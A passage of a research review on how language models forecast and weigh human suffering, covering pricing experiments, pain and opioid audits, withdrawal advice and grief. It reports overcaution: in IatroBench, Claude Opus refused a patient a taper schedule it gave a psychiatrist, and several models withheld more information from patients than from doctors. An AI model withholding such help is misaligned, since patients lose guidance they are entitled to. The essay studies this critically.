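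Two other studies used repeated or momentary ratings, but neither tested whether models could predict how bad a person would feel. *From Wearables to Warnings* (2025) tested whether four models could use a day of readings from a wearable device to tell if a patient with chronic pain and opioid use disorder was likely to have a spike in self-reported pain that morning or evening. The models did not have to predict how severe the spike would be. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that models' ratings of momentary happiness started from a higher baseline than people's, but the models were rating their own happiness.

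Researchers have studied grief even less. Only 23 of the Reddit comments that Inoshita and colleagues used were labeled as grief, too few to reliably compare a model's estimates even with observers' ratings. We can't tell from these results whether a model's forecast of a widow's next six months is too gloomy or too hopeful.

### Which human errors the results resemble

There is little evidence so far that models show anything like the hot-cold empathy gap, which would lead them to underestimate urgent states. None of these studies compared a model's estimate of craving or acute pain with ratings from people who were feeling it. The closest evidence is the milder words for fury and terror. The low estimates of anxiety and depression in people at risk of schizophrenia are also consistent with such a gap, although they were low compared with a clinical scale and not necessarily with the patients'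 own account. GPT-4's high ratings of fibromyalgia pain are the opposite of what the gap would produce.

Compression, the tendency of estimates to fall too close to the average, explains much of the pattern of large errors that the models make for the least satisfied people. It also makes a method underrate the happiest people. A regression makes the same kind of error, so these errors alone don't show that the models fail to understand misery.

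The exaggerated effects of illness and unemployment look more like the impact bias. Healthy people make a similar mistake about life with diabetes or on dialysis. The models exaggerated the effect of unemployment even though people often don't fully get over losing a job. However, people answered the survey only once, so it can't show that the models overestimated how long unhappiness lasts. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tested fairly small models that newer ones have since replaced.

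Neither bias would explain the models' other errors, such as overrating education, underrating personal freedom and missing most of the differences between countries. People also show a gap between in-groups and out-groups, but it depends on who is suffering, not on the observer's bodily state or on how long the suffering lasts.

A model can both compress its estimates and exaggerate effects if it treats people as examples of a type, which Powdthavee notes other researchers have called "typological reasoning". Suppose two unemployed women in poor health rate their lives at 7 and 2. If a model estimates 4 for both, its estimates are half a point too low on average but two points too high for the woman who is worse off.

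## How models trade a person's discomfort against money and results

An accurate estimate of someone's suffering helps them only if it affects the decision. To measure this effect, researchers tell a model what discomfort a choice involves and vary what the person gets in return. If a model accepts €20 on a user's behalf for an hour of hunger but refuses €10, the least it will accept for that hour is somewhere between the two amounts.

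### Reading a price from yes-or-no answers

Asking a model to name its price would be simpler, but what models say about an outcome is a poor guide to what they choose, as Marks and Vollberg found with gambles. Researchers therefore make many separate offers and record only whether the model accepts. Because models answer with some randomness, offers near the threshold get a mixture of yes and no. A *logistic curve*, which is shaped like a stretched S, summarises the answers:

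chance of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × offer))

The number b describes how quickly acceptance rises with the offer, and changing a shifts the whole curve left or right. The price of the discomfort is the offer the model accepts half the time, which is −a ÷ b. If a is −4 and b is 0.8, the price is €5, and the model accepts €3 about 17 percent of the time and €7 about 83 percent of the time.

The method assumes that raising the offer never makes acceptance less likely. The price also depends on both how bad the discomfort is and how much the money matters to the user. A price of €5 could come from a model that treats an hour's hunger as trivial or from one that treats €5 as a lot of money.

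### Four discomforts and six models

Besides the late food delivery, Cedro and colleagues tested three other situations. The user would sit longer in a waiting room with snacks and a toilet, walk to an appointment elsewhere in the city, or receive a painful but not dangerous electric shock in a social science experiment. The strength of the shocks ran from 0, which the user could not feel, to 100, the most the user was willing to take. Each prompt told the model to decide for the user and to answer only "Yes" or "No". To find the prices below, the researchers offered 100 different amounts for each discomfort, from €0.10 to €1,000.

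| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Hungry for 60 minutes | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

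Llama accepted a shock at half the user's tolerance for about €1, while GPT-4o required about €149. Mixtral refused every offer for that shock and also turned down €1,000 for one at a tenth of the maximum. Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock up to two thirds of the maximum.

The models can't be ranked from careless to protective, because the order changes with the type of discomfort. Claude required the most money to let the user go hungry but accepted the shock for less than €5. Mixtral, which refused all shocks, let the user go hungry for an hour for less than ten cents. The five models other than Mixtral put a higher price on waiting for food than on waiting for an appointment, which suggests that their prices reflected the hunger as well as the lost time. The difference ranged from about €2 for Gemini to €41 for Claude, but it is only a rough measure of how much hunger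 added to the price, since the two situations also differ in other ways.

Some answers would suit hardly any user. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about €1. In at least one of the four situations, every model rejected or undervalued money that involved no discomfort. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious, which is also how people tend to react to free money. DeepSeek and Llama sometimes refused round sums such as €10 or €100 while accepting sums close to them, and in those cases a single price describes the model's choices badly.

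Small changes to the waiting prompt also affected the prices. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, all six prices fell. Mixtral's dropped from €7.95 to €0.55 and GPT-4o's from €5.32 to €3.23, but Claude's only from €11.09 to €10.50. The reasoning also helped in one way, by making the models much less likely to refuse free money. Rewriting the prompt in the first person, as a user asking for help with a decision, cut GPT-4o's price to €2.49 and Claude's to €6.74 but raised DeepSeek's from €1.82 to €4.41. Llama's price hardly changed with any rewording in English, but it rose above €1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese. The researchers did not try these variations on the shock, so it is unclear how stable GPT-4o's price of €149 is.

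The study had no human participants and gives no figures for what people would accept, so it can't show that any model gives discomfort too little weight. One euro for a shock halfway to the user's limit sounds low, but the prompt doesn't say how long the shock lasts, and some people might take the money for a brief one. The study does show inconsistency. If two versions of the same offer produce prices of €7.95 and €0.55, at least one of them is wrong for any given user, whatever the right price is. Newer models have since replaced all six.

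### The same wait in 193 countries

Some newer models are just as inconsistent. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave the waiting prompt to five newer models and added the user's country of residence. They used three wordings with the same content and offers from $1 to $25. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 gave similar prices with all three wordings. Mistral Large 3's average prices for each continent were between $9 and $18 with two of the wordings, but with the third, its price was at least $25 in all 193 countries.

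All five models put the highest average price on an hour in Europe, and most put the lowest on an hour in Africa. DeepSeek's averages were $6.60 for Europe and $2.30 for Africa, and GLM's were $6.30 and $1.10. In these two models, average income accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in price between countries.

These differences could arise because an extra dollar matters more to someone with little money, so a poorer user may reasonably accept less for the same dull hour. They could also arise because the models give Africans' discomfort less weight. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to offer something other than money, or compare users with the same income in different countries. He et al. don't say which prices would be fair, and their study had no human participants.

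### What people would pay

Other studies compare models' prices with people's. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) asked GPT-4o to rank 13 ways of making the same drive, which differed in cost, duration and whether trucks would be on the road. The prompt gave the model an identity, such as a man in his twenties who earns $15 an hour. Its rankings implied that saving an hour of travel was worth $7.92 on average. People who had ranked the same options in an older study valued the hour at $6.02 to $10.56, adjusted for inflation.

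GPT-4o's valuations matched people's on average but varied too little from person to person. It valued the hour at $6.74 for someone earning $15 an hour and at $8.77 for someone earning $50, an increase of only 30 percent for more than triple the income. Researchers find that people's own valuations rise more with income. Models' predictions of life satisfaction also varied too little between people.

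Comfort played a larger part in an experiment with hotel rooms. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between two rooms on a user's behalf, 240 times. The rooms differed in price and in features such as the view, access to a club with breakfast and evening cocktails, and free cancellation. The researchers then fitted a logistic model and calculated the price of each feature by dividing its weight by the weight on money. The table shows some of these prices in Hong Kong dollars, averaged over both orders in which the rooms appeared. The figures for people come from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel.

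| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 771 | 352 | 240 | 252 |
| Access to the club | 437 | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,425 | 730 | 421 |

People would pay most for the view, which offers only pleasure. The models put much higher prices on the club and on cancellation, both of which can save the guest money. Much of the difference may come from the prompt's wording rather than from models undervaluing what people feel. The prompt described the club's services in some detail and the view in a couple of words. When the researchers shortened the description of the club, its price fell by almost half. When they added a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats, the price of the view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. Wording could also affect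 how models weigh suffering, so that they give more weight to a paragraph about nausea than to the single word "pain".

Information about the user had even larger effects. When the prompt described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. Even a student on a tight budget would probably pay slightly more for a much better room, so the model treated a strong preference as an absolute rule. Reusens and colleagues use the human prices only for scale, not as correct answers.

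In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave about 2,900 Americans and GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers varied the income in each story at random and sometimes added a sentence about hardship at work, such as stress or irregular hours. They compared how strongly hardship and income affected the choices to express hardship as an amount of income.

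The estimates imply that GPT-5.4 priced hardship about 31 percent lower than people did when it answered directly, and about 75 percent higher when it reasoned first. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results are compatible with GPT-5.4 pricing hardship as people do. They also suggest that reasoning does not always lead a model to give discomfort less weight, even though the prices for waiting were lower with reasoning.

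In both the driving and the life-story experiments, though, the model answered as if it were the person concerned. A model that can imitate people's choices may still choose differently when it acts for a user.

### Who gets the unpleasant work

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) had people and models make the same decisions on someone else's behalf. Each played a manager deciding whether to give a project to an employee or an AI system. The manager learned how much more or less accurate the employee would be than the AI, and how much more or less the employee would enjoy the project than their usual task, both in points from −100 to 100.

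The model has little to forecast because the prompt gives the employee's enjoyment. But in the food-delivery prompt, a model had to judge how bad an hour of hunger would be, so a low price could reflect an underestimate of the hunger, a low weight on it, or both.

The 315 projects covered accuracy differences of up to 35 points in either direction and the full range of enjoyment. In the first experiment, 200 Americans made 63 decisions each. Collins and colleagues summarised these with a logistic model:

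chance of choosing the employee = σ(offset + β_acc × accuracy difference + β_enj × enjoyment)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before, and the accuracy difference is the employee's accuracy minus the AI's. The offset allows for a general preference for the employee or the AI. For people, β_acc was about 0.09 and β_enj about 0.03. Dividing the first by the second, before rounding, gives an exchange rate of 3.46, which is how many points of enjoyment it took to make up for one point of accuracy. A higher exchange rate means that enjoyment counts for less relative to accuracy.

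Participants gave aversion more weight than pleasure. Their exchange rate was 3.01 for projects that the employee would enjoy less than their usual task and 4.05 for projects that they would enjoy more. With the offset ignored, participants would tend to spare an employee who was 20 points more accurate than the AI once the project was more than 60 points less enjoyable than the usual task. They would tend to give the project to an employee who was 20 points less accurate than the AI only if it was at least 81 points more enjoyable. This resembles loss aversion, except that the loss would fall on somebody else.

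The researchers gave the same projects to 21 models from seven families, 40 times each. Most of the models took enjoyment into account. Eight had an exchange rate significantly higher than people's, meaning they counted enjoyment less than people did, and five had a significantly lower rate. The eight higher rates ranged from about 4 to 25. At a rate above 20, enjoyment can never outweigh a difference in accuracy in this experiment, because the smallest accuracy difference was 5 points and the highest enjoyment was 100.

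Eighteen models gave pleasure and aversion different weights. Twelve gave aversion more weight, as people did, and six gave pleasure more. An employer who switched models could therefore change who gets the dull work without noticing. The direction of the error depends on the model, so the results don't support a general claim that models neglect feelings.

Each model saw only one version of the instructions, and the waiting and hotel experiments suggest that a different wording could have changed the models' exchange rates. The researchers did check whether presentation mattered for people. A further 39 participants saw the same kind of projects on sliders without numbers, and their exchange rate did not differ significantly from that of the other participants.

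### When the stakes are high

In a second experiment with 600 new participants, each project also carried a label of low, medium or high stakes. People's exchange rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. The models' rates rose much more steeply, with a median increase of 18 points from low to high stakes, compared with about 3 for people.

Compared with people, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight at low stakes, but 19 gave it less at high stakes. At high stakes, eleven models had an exchange rate above 20, and five, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, never chose the less accurate worker for the sake of enjoyment. A test at only one level of stakes would have suggested that most models give people's feelings too much weight or too little, depending on the level chosen.

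Collins and colleagues could measure the reasoning of ten models, and nine of them reasoned at less length about high-stakes projects than about low-stakes ones. When the stakes were high, the models may have been applying a simple rule, such as always choosing the more accurate worker, instead of weighing the two considerations. But the length of a model's reasoning is only a rough sign of how it reached a decision.

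Giving comfort less weight when more is at stake can be reasonable. If a point of accuracy matters ten times as much in an important project, and the work is just as unpleasant either way, the exchange rate should be ten times as high. People's rate only doubled, so by this reasoning they may respond too little to the stakes, and some of the models may come closer to the right response. But the instructions don't specify how much more important a high-stakes project is, so neither response is clearly correct.

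A strict rule is also easy to predict and check, and the manager can make up for the unpleasant work with extra pay or a better project next time.

But even ten times the weight is finite. A model with an exchange rate above 20 would assign an employee the most unpleasant project on the scale to gain five points of accuracy. "High stakes" also meant only that the project was very important to the organisation, not that anyone's life or health depended on it. If a model stops considering comfort whenever a project has that label, whoever applies the label decides whether the employee's feelings count, and managers have good reasons to call their own projects important. This would be more worrying in medicine, where high stakes and severe suffering often occur together.

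The participants' choices suggest a less extreme rule. At low stakes, their exchange rates for pleasant and unpleasant projects did not differ significantly. At high stakes, the rate was 2.37 points higher for pleasant projects. People still gave considerable weight to sparing someone unpleasant work, but less to giving them work they would enjoy. Important work may justify denying someone a pleasure more readily than making them miserable. A model could follow that principle and still give accuracy much more weight at high stakes.

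These participants may also be the wrong reference group, in which case a difference from them would not by itself show a weighting error. They were online survey workers imagining they were managers. The employees who would have to do the work might give their own enjoyment more weight, or willingly put up with a dull month for an important project. Experienced managers would also think about resignations, which the experiment left out by assigning a different employee to each project.

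### From a disliked task to severe pain

The lowest score for enjoyment, −100, meant "much less enjoyable" than the employee's usual task. Someone who normally does interesting work might give that score to a week of dull forms. Severe pain is far outside this range, and the experiment doesn't show that a model's exchange rate would stay the same for it. Pain is also a visceral state that changes what a person wants, so someone may be unable to keep to a painful plan even if they would have put up with a boring one.

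The prices that Cedro and colleagues found are another reason for caution. Mixtral accepted hunger for almost no money but refused any sum for a shock, while Claude required more money for an hour's hunger than for a shock at half the user's tolerance. If a model's treatment of hunger is such a poor guide to its treatment of pain, its treatment of dull work is probably a poor guide too. A model that weighs tedium much as people do could still give a patient's pain too little weight, or refuse to trade pain for anything because of its safety training.

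The effect of the stakes may carry over more readily and would be easy to test. Researchers could describe the same pain in several cases, vary only the importance of the competing goal, and ask people and models to decide for the same person.

Such a comparison would need care because people may give up less for others than they say they would, as FeldmanHall's experiments with shocks showed. No employee in the allocation experiment had to do the unpleasant work, so the participants may also have given its unpleasantness more weight than they would in a real workplace. If so, a model could match what people say they would do and still be more considerate than they are in practice.

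## What models advise when treatment, withdrawal or loss will hurt

Long waits and dull projects cause mild discomfort, while severe discomfort comes up mostly when people ask models for medical or personal advice. Researchers have tested that advice for fairness, safety and agreement with doctors, but seldom for whether it gives suffering the right weight.

### Pain and painkillers

In the United States, emergency departments have given opioids to non-Hispanic White patients more often than to others. In one emergency-department study of patients with similar pain scores, 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid. In another study that Young and Matthews cite, half of the White medical trainees held false beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and these trainees gave a Black patient lower pain ratings.

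Young and Matthews tested whether models had learned the same disparities. In the larger part of their audit, from November 2026, they tested 17 models, some at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 24 configurations. They used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. They changed only the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name, and compared each answer with the one for a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. When the researchers corrected within each model separately, six differences were significant, and all six favoured Black patients.

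On the Q-Pain cases, no difference in pain ratings exceeded 0.17 points out of 10. The opioid results are less precise, and for some models a difference of around 16 percentage points remains possible. *PAINT* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites two other audits that found bias in models' advice on opioids and pain. In a palliative-care test designed to provoke bias, experts found it in a third of GPT-4o's answers. Young and Matthews limit their conclusion to short cases with brief, structured answers.

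A model could treat all patients equally and still misjudge everyone's pain. Llama 3.2's rating for each of the six original cases stayed the same whoever the patient was, so it would have passed the audit even if all its ratings had been far too low. The invented cases have no real patients whose own ratings could show whether the model's were accurate.

The standard used to judge a model can hide suffering. In a study of knee X-rays that Zhang and colleagues cite, radiologists' severity grades explained only a small part of the racial gap in reported pain, while a model trained on patients' own reports explained much more. Even a model that matched the radiologists' grades perfectly, regardless of the patient's race, would have missed much of the pain patients felt.

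In Young and Matthews's audit, answers varied far more from model to model than from patient to patient. The table shows how some of the models answered the Q-Pain cases when the patient was a White man.

| Model | Average pain rating | Offered an opioid | Chose the high dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.5 | 74% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.7 | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3 | 95% | 50% |
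| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no reasoning | 7.6 | 97% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning | 8.0 | 84% | 8% |
| gpt-oss 120B, little reasoning | 7.7 | 97% | 36% |
| gpt-oss 120B, much reasoning | 8.1 | 89% | 16% |

Gemma and Llama rated the pain almost identically, but Llama chose the high dose about 15 times as often. The clinician's reference answer was the low dose in all 50 cases, and Llama gave that answer in 5 percent of its responses. Young and Matthews don't treat the reference answer as a standard of care, since some patients may need more.

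With more reasoning, DeepSeek and gpt-oss rated the pain higher but offered opioids less often. They may have given more thought to dependence and other risks, which would be sensible, especially as withdrawal also hurts. Or they may have become more cautious without weighing the extra pain. The models gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, but Young and Matthews didn't analyse these explanations. By contrast, reasoning barely changed GLM-4.6's pain ratings or how often it offered an opioid, though it chose the high dose less often.

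Even two copies of the same model gave different advice. Gemma 3 12B chose the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than on the researchers' own computer, while its pain ratings hardly changed. The local copy stored the model's numbers less precisely, but the software and prompt format also differed, so the cause is unclear. A hospital that runs its own copy can't assume an audit of another copy applies to its own.

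### When the treatment is the burden

Many treatments cause suffering. A patient with advanced cancer may have to choose between more chemotherapy and care aimed only at comfort, and good doctors may disagree about which to recommend. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 dilemmas of this kind, in fields from palliative care to psychiatry, each with two medically reasonable options. Twenty-five physicians chose once in each case, and 12 models chose ten times in each.

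The researchers measured disagreement as *entropy*:

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that favour the first option. Entropy is 0 when all answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of about 18 to 7. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models, so each gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians most.

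This compares variation between doctors with variation within a single model. A doctor who answered the same case ten times might be as consistent as a model, and different models did disagree with one another. The concern is that patients who all use one model will mostly hear the same view on whether a harsh treatment is worth it, instead of the range of views they would hear from different doctors.

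Chandak and colleagues also estimated what priorities lay behind the choices. They used four principles from medical ethics: *autonomy* (respecting the patient's wishes), *beneficence* (acting in the patient's interest), *nonmaleficence* (avoiding foreseeable harm) and *justice*. Each option scored +1 on a principle it promoted, −1 on one it violated and 0 otherwise. A logistic model then found the weights that best explained the choices:

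log-odds of choosing option 1 = w_A × Δ_A + w_B × Δ_B + w_N × Δ_N + w_J × Δ_J

Each Δ is the first option's score on a principle minus the second option's, and each w is the weight on that principle. By this measure, most models fell within the physicians' range. The scores are partly a matter of opinion, since pairs of physicians who rescored the options agreed only 59 percent of the time.

The weight a model places on nonmaleficence is an imperfect measure of its concern for suffering, because foreseeable harm includes deaths and injuries that the patient may never feel, and some suffering counts under other principles. In one case, a model chooses whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. The hold scores +1 on nonmaleficence and −1 on autonomy, so a model that chooses it appears more concerned with avoiding harm, even though being held can be frightening and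 humiliating. Conversely, a model that lets patients refuse treatments they dread may seem to value only their autonomy, even if it is also sparing them pain.

Decision theory has a simple rule for how the burden of a treatment should affect a recommendation. Doctors should treat when the probability that the patient has the disease is above a threshold:

threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

The harm is how much treatment hurts someone without the disease, and the benefit is how much it helps someone who has it. Suppose the benefit is 9 units and the harm, mostly nausea, is 1. Treatment is then worthwhile if the chance of disease is above a threshold of 10 percent, so a patient with a 15 percent chance should take it. If nausea is so much worse for this patient that the harm is 3 units, the threshold rises to 25 percent and the patient should decline.

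*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models adjust in this way when told how bad each kind of error is. The models classified the diabetes risk of 768 patients as high or low from their records. The prompts said how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, with ratios of up to 20 to 1. By the same rule, a model should call the risk high when the chance of diabetes is at least about 5 percent if a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and at least about 95 percent if a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a missed case.

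The researchers could tell from every model's activations which mistake the prompt described as worse. But the models used this information correctly in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. Larger numbers mostly pushed a model's answers in the same direction, whichever mistake they applied to. In Bianco and Shiller's experiment, Gemma's activations likewise showed how strong a pain was, though the pain barely affected its choices.

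The harms in this test were missed diagnoses and false alarms, not discomfort. The models date from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result shows that stating a treatment's burden in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the advice will shift in the right direction.

### Withdrawal and craving

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) describes a patient who has taken 2 mg of the benzodiazepine alprazolam three times a day for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, and the family doctor won't prescribe the drug. The patient has ten days of pills left, can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks how to taper safely. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus refused to give a tapering schedule. It warned against stopping suddenly, listed signs of an emergency and suggested ways to get a prescription to cover the gap. When a psychiatrist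 asked about the same situation, Claude gave a schedule in all five replies.

There is a reasonable case for the refusal, because the patient has too few pills for a safe taper. Ten days' supply at 6 mg a day is 60 mg. Brunner and colleagues advise that cuts should typically not exceed 25 percent every two weeks. Even if the patient immediately cut the dose by 25 percent, to 4.5 mg a day, the first two weeks would take 63 mg. Claude told the psychiatrist, too, that a ten-day taper was unsafe or lacked evidence. The patient needs a new prescription more than a schedule. But if nobody will prescribe more, the patient still has to decide how to take the remaining pills, and Gringras's reference answer includes a ten-day plan as an incomplete emergency measure.

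Across 22 such pairs of questions, five models left out more of the important information when a patient asked than when a doctor did. The average gap was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4. Claude graded the replies, including its own. Gemini 3 Flash's grades gave a smaller average gap of 0.22, and a gap of only 0.06 for Claude's replies. The doctors' questions also differed in wording and in some clinical details, so the gap doesn't come only from who was asking.

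Gringras scored whether a reply gave the patient a workable plan and whether it said anything dangerous. A reply with a good schedule could get a perfect score without preparing the patient for weeks of anxiety and poor sleep. The benchmark therefore can't show whether models underestimate the suffering withdrawal causes, though a model that withholds a plan can still add to that suffering.

Models also give opioid users who ask about withdrawal different answers than they give professionals. *Who's Asking?* (Kaur, Ayad and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,107 questions from an online forum for people recovering from opioid use and had a model rewrite each one as a patient, a relative or friend, and a professional might ask it. Five models' answers to patients, relatives and friends scored 17 percent higher for support and 19 percent lower for knowledge than their answers to professionals.

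In one of their examples, someone on the third day of withdrawal can't sleep, keeps vomiting and asks how to make it bearable. This person may well prefer a kind, simple answer to a lecture on pharmacology, but they also need to know whether tomorrow will be worse and when the vomiting usually stops. A more supportive, less informative answer might leave that out, and the overall knowledge score doesn't show whether it did.

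Models warn people about dependence before they start taking a benzodiazepine. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, asked 41 models what they would recommend in 19 situations, mostly psychiatric disorders. They wrote three versions of each situation, as a clinician, a caregiver and the person affected might describe it. For generalised anxiety, 541 responses mentioned a benzodiazepine, and 539 of them warned of dependence, set a time limit or said it wasn't the first choice. The two exceptions came from older models. None of these cautions describes what withdrawal feels like, and the typical caution for patients was as brief as "tolerance and dependence develop quickly".

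The same audit found that models often don't mention a treatment for urges unless the user asks about medication. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder. When users asked only what the models would recommend, the models suggested it in 92 percent of responses to clinicians, 36 percent to caregivers and 18 percent to patients. When patients asked directly about medication, 79 percent of responses suggested it.

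Twenty models never mentioned lisdexamfetamine to patients unprompted, yet rated it 2.2 on average for them on a scale from −3 to 3, so low ratings don't explain the omission. Some of the gap between answers to clinicians and patients may arise because clinicians' descriptions always named the disorder, while most of the patients' descriptions gave only symptoms. Lisdexamfetamine is also a stimulant with risks, so a model may reasonably leave it to a prescriber to bring up, but a patient who doesn't know that such a drug exists can't ask about it.

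Staying on a drug can also hurt. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) includes a scenario in which a user with severe side effects from an antidepressant has lost access to a psychiatrist and asks for a tapering schedule. The model can explain the risks and point to affordable care, or give the standard schedule with warnings. One argument for giving the schedule is that the user is suffering now and might otherwise stop abruptly. But stopping may also cause suffering, including severe depression. A model could easily give more weight to the side effects, because the user has described them and nobody has yet described the withdrawal. In the hotel experiment, a longer description of a feature was enough to raise its price.

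A taper plan should also change with how bad the withdrawal gets. According to *Benzodiazepine receptor agonist deprescribing principles for long-term use and dependence*, which draws on a panel of 35 clinicians, patient advocates and others, standard tapers may fail or cause harm when withdrawal goes unrecognised. The experiments by Gringras, Kaur and colleagues and Flathers and colleagues all used single questions, so they can't show whether a model would slow a taper if a patient reported in the third week that it had become unbearable.

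### Bereavement, personal advice and the end of life

One of the 19 situations Flathers and colleagues gave to models was a person whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, a case in which treatment was probably unnecessary. The models mostly didn't treat this ordinary grief as an illness, as they might have if they had exaggerated how long it would hurt. Asked an open question, they suggested 5.0 interventions on average, compared with 11.8 across all 19 situations. A therapy for complicated grief came up in 246 responses, but 211 of them said it wasn't needed yet or would be needed only if the grief persisted. This fits the rule that prolonged grief disorder can be diagnosed only when at least a year has passed since the death.

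More than half of the responses recommended supportive therapy, which the models rated at 2.8 on the same scale, compared with 1.8 for no therapy. The models may have overestimated the grief, but therapy may also be worth having just because the first weeks are hard. When the question asked about apps, 84 percent of responses recommended the meditation app Calm, compared with 1.1 percent when it didn't. The audit counted treatments and didn't record how long the models expected the grief to last, so it can't show whether their forecasts were right.

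On personal problems more generally, models nearly always reassure people. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* compared model and human replies to 1,280 situations that people had posted on Reddit. Between 91 and almost 100 percent of the replies from three leading models were of a type that comforts people and supports their own judgement. Only 46 percent of the human replies were of that type, and the rest included more practical and more challenging ones. The figures combine very different problems, so they don't show how models respond to a death or a break-up in particular.

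People tend to overestimate how intensely and how long a loss will hurt (the impact bias), so reassurance after a loss can be accurate, but it would mislead the minority whose grief stays severe for years. The models' habit of reassuring people seems to come partly from post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the share of reassuring replies rose from 27 percent in the base model to 74 percent in the finished assistant.

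Less reassuring advice isn't necessarily better. When the researchers trained the assistant to imitate human replies, its advice became more varied, but much of its new criticism was cynical. People with experience giving advice ranked the original assistant higher about three quarters of the time, even when asked which reply would help more in the long term.

A test of end-of-life advice has to weight suffering against survival. IatroBench includes six scenarios about terminal illness and advance planning, in which the patient needs an honest prognosis. It weights scenarios by clinical severity. These six usually get a weight of 2.5 and emergencies get 4, so the same omission counts 1.6 times as much in an emergency. That makes sense for preventing deaths, but a measure of suffering might reverse the order, because a dying patient whose pain nobody has planned for can suffer for weeks.

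### Losing an AI companion

Some people have friendships or romances with chatbots, which a company can change or shut down. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied what people wrote online after such losses. They identified 30 losses, including the closure of the companion service Soulmate and the removal of erotic role-play from another, Replika. For 19 of these, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. They used classifiers to detect expressions of distress and compared the trends with those in unrelated forums.

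The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 percent when the change happened. If 5 percent of posts had been anxious before, about 5.5 percent were afterwards. The odds rose by about 6 percent for stress and 11 percent for suicidal thoughts, though the estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain and compatible with no change. Stress then fell by about 0.4 percent a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the increase would disappear after about 15 days, just beyond the end of the study, but this estimate is also uncertain.

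Distress rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as the companion itself or a form of intimacy. Relative to the earlier trend, the odds of suicidal expression right after such a loss were about 46 percent higher than after other changes. The odds of expressing loneliness, measured the same way, were about 49 percent higher when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations, than when it did. That difference shrank by about 4 percent a day, but when the company hadn't properly explained the change in advance, expressions of depression grew over the two weeks after it.

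Safety measures can cause distress too. Half of the 30 changes were at least partly a response to safety concerns, regulation or similar outside rules. They included Character.AI's decision to stop open-ended chats for users under 18, which followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user. The distress such a change causes is a reason to give notice and help people through it, but it doesn't show that the change was wrong.

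Two weeks is too short to show how long this kind of grief lasts. The study followed forums rather than individuals, so part of the fall in stress could be due to unhappy users leaving. It also selected most of the changes partly because users had reacted badly to them, which probably makes the typical effect look larger than it is. On this evidence, a model could reasonably tell someone who has just lost a companion that the first days are often hard, but not when they will feel better.

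## How to test whether a model underweights suffering

To test whether a model gives suffering enough weight, researchers need a measure of how much people suffer, so they can check the model's forecast. They also need a reference group whose choices show how much that suffering should count. Researchers could use several different measures and reference groups, and the same model can appear to give suffering too little weight by one standard and too much by another.

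### Momentary reports and memories

The most direct way to measure suffering is through momentary reports, in which people rate how bad they feel while the feeling lasts and researchers add up the ratings. Ten days at 8 out of 10 come to 80 *point-days*. This total counts every bad day, even those the person later forgets. But it also treats one day at 8 as equal to eight days at 1, which many people would dispute, and it assumes that two people mean the same thing by an 8. Momentary reports also take a lot of work to collect, and the people who feel worst may be the first to stop answering.

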